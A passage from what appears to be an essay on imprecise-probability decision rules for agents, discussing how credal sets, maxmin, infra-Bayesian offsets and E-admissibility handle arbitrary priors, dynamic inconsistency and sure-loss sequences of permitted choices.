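A credal set replaces one arbitrary number with two, its lower and upper bounds. If the lever agent's set starts at $p = 0.2$, the uncertain lever has a worst case of 0.32, so the agent prefers a sure 0.33. If the set starts at 0.25, the worst case is 0.35 and the agent prefers the lever. Nothing in the agent's evidence favors either starting point. Rinard conjectures that the problem has no full solution, because no formal representation of belief can be both completely accurate and as specific as possible. Defenders can answer that a single prior is even more arbitrary. *Should you go with your best guess?* asks whether we must always judge one outcome more likely than, less likely than or exactly as likely as another, or may sometimes leave the comparison indeterminate. The defenders' reply is fair as a point about belief, but a maxmin agent acts on the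 edge of its set, which is the part its designers are likely to have thought about least.

The coin example also shows that an agent's plans can conflict with its later choices. Before hearing the report, a maxmin agent wants to bet whatever the report says, but after hearing it, the agent no longer wants to. If it can rewrite itself, it expects to gain 0.1 by installing a successor that sticks to the plan. The theorem that rational agents in effect leave themselves unchanged covers only agents with a single prior, so it doesn't apply here. The infra-Bayesian offset removes the conflict, but someone who thinks a decision should depend only on possibilities that are still open will find the offset as odd as the conflict.

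An agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility doesn't plan for the worst case, but these rules often permit several options without favouring any of them. A series of permitted choices can leave the agent worse off for certain. With $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent may swap the uncertain lever for the steady one, since neither is better under every prior. For the same reason, it may then swap the steady lever for an uncertain lever that pays 0.01 less than the original, so it has lost 0.01 under every prior in its set. An agent that remembers its first swap can refuse the second, but it still needs a way to choose when several options remain. If it uses one prior from the set to break ties, its behaviour again depends on a single prior.
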